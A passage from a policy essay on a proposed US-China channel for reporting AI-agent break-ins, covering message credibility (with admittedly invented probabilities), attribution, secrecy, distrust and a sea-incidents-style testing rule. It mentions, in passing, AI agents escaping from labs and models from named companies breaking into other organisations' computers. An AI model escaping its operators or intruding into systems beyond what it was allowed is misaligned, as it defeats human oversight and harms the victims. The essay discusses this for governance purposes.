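A message saying that a break-in was accidental is less reassuring if an attacker would be likely to send it too. Suppose Beijing initially thinks the break-in is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. Suppose it also expects Washington to report 90 percent of accidents and to pass off 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents.

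| Situation | Chance that the break-in was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Before Beijing knows whether a message will come | 50% |
| Washington reports an accident | 25% |
| Washington sends nothing | 88% |
| Washington reports an accident, but Beijing expects it to disguise 90% of attacks | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a channel has a drawback as well as a benefit. Once Beijing expects Washington to report accidents, it will take silence as a sign of guilt, even if the company simply has not noticed yet that the agent has escaped. And if Beijing thinks Washington would lie whenever it suited, the message is worthless. A message is more credible if it explains how to find and remove the agent, because an attacker who told the victim this would ruin its own operation.

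The channel could fail at several points, starting with attribution. An AI agent can work through rented or stolen computers in other countries, and the company that made a model is often not the one running it. Many Chinese companies release models that anyone can download. If somebody in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, Beijing might have no records to check, and Washington might not believe it had none.

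Secrecy is likely to be a bigger problem. A company that fears lawsuits or lost customers has a reason to investigate quietly before telling anyone. Chinese officials, as the victims, would also have a reason to keep quiet, because confirming a break-in would reveal how well they can detect one, and perhaps that a particular system exists. Both governments would have strong reasons to say nothing if the agent belonged to an intelligence agency or got into a military network, which is also when misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

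Finally, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. China has often withheld military talks when it was angry with the United States, which is when an incident channel would matter most.

### Reasons for distrust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip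 row*).

Beijing already suspects that American calls to slow AI down, such as Amodei's, are meant to protect American dominance. Asia Times (2026) reports a different suspicion among Chinese state media and commentators, that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared it was falling behind. They pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries in July. The two suspicions differ on who is winning, but in both, American talk about shared danger is really about the rivalry.

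American officials have given them grounds for this. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, told Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026) that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That fairly summarizes Bessent's position, which conflicts with the terms Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi had set out in September, when he said that fairness meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" (Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement from Chinese state media).

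Washington's distrust is partly about Chinese AI models. Bessent called them dangerous and said that any AI-based attack comes from them. Some attackers may well use Chinese models, but taken literally, his claim exaggerates the threat from them, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. American officials have better reason to worry about Chinese secrecy. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a laboratory, they would depend on Beijing to tell them, and local officials or companies might hide the escape from Beijing.

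The friendly language in Shenzhen also has explanations other than fear of AI. Xi and Trump both had reasons to announce progress on something that required little of them. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Trump was Xi's best option and that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers.

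### Trust or a substitute for limits

Supporters of small steps argue that rivals have to start with something easy. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, made this argument about farm trade, saying that an early result can build trust for harder subjects. The same could be true of AI. Officials who have handled a minor incident together would know whom to call in a serious one, and each government would learn whether the other tells the truth. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

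The opposing argument is that small steps take the place of limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Politicians can also point to a dialogue when voters ask what they are doing about AI, much as the 1963 test ban relieved public pressure for a wider ban. An incident channel also does nothing to reduce the pressure to race. In the first section's game, a government holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, and a report about an escaped AI agent is very little evidence of what the rival will do.

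Which argument is right depends mainly on whether the two governments would have agreed on limits without the channel. There is little sign in 2026 that they would have. Trump opposed strong controls and Beijing distrusted American proposals for a slowdown, so the channel probably did not take the place of anything better. That could change if leaders become more frightened of AI, and talks that produced only meetings would then not justify delaying limits.

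A middle course is also possible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which barred their navies from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships but did not limit the ships themselves. The United States and China could similarly agree that companies must test hacking agents only on computers with no internet connection. Compliance would be hard to verify, but an agent found in a Chinese port's computers would be good evidence that a company had broken the rule.
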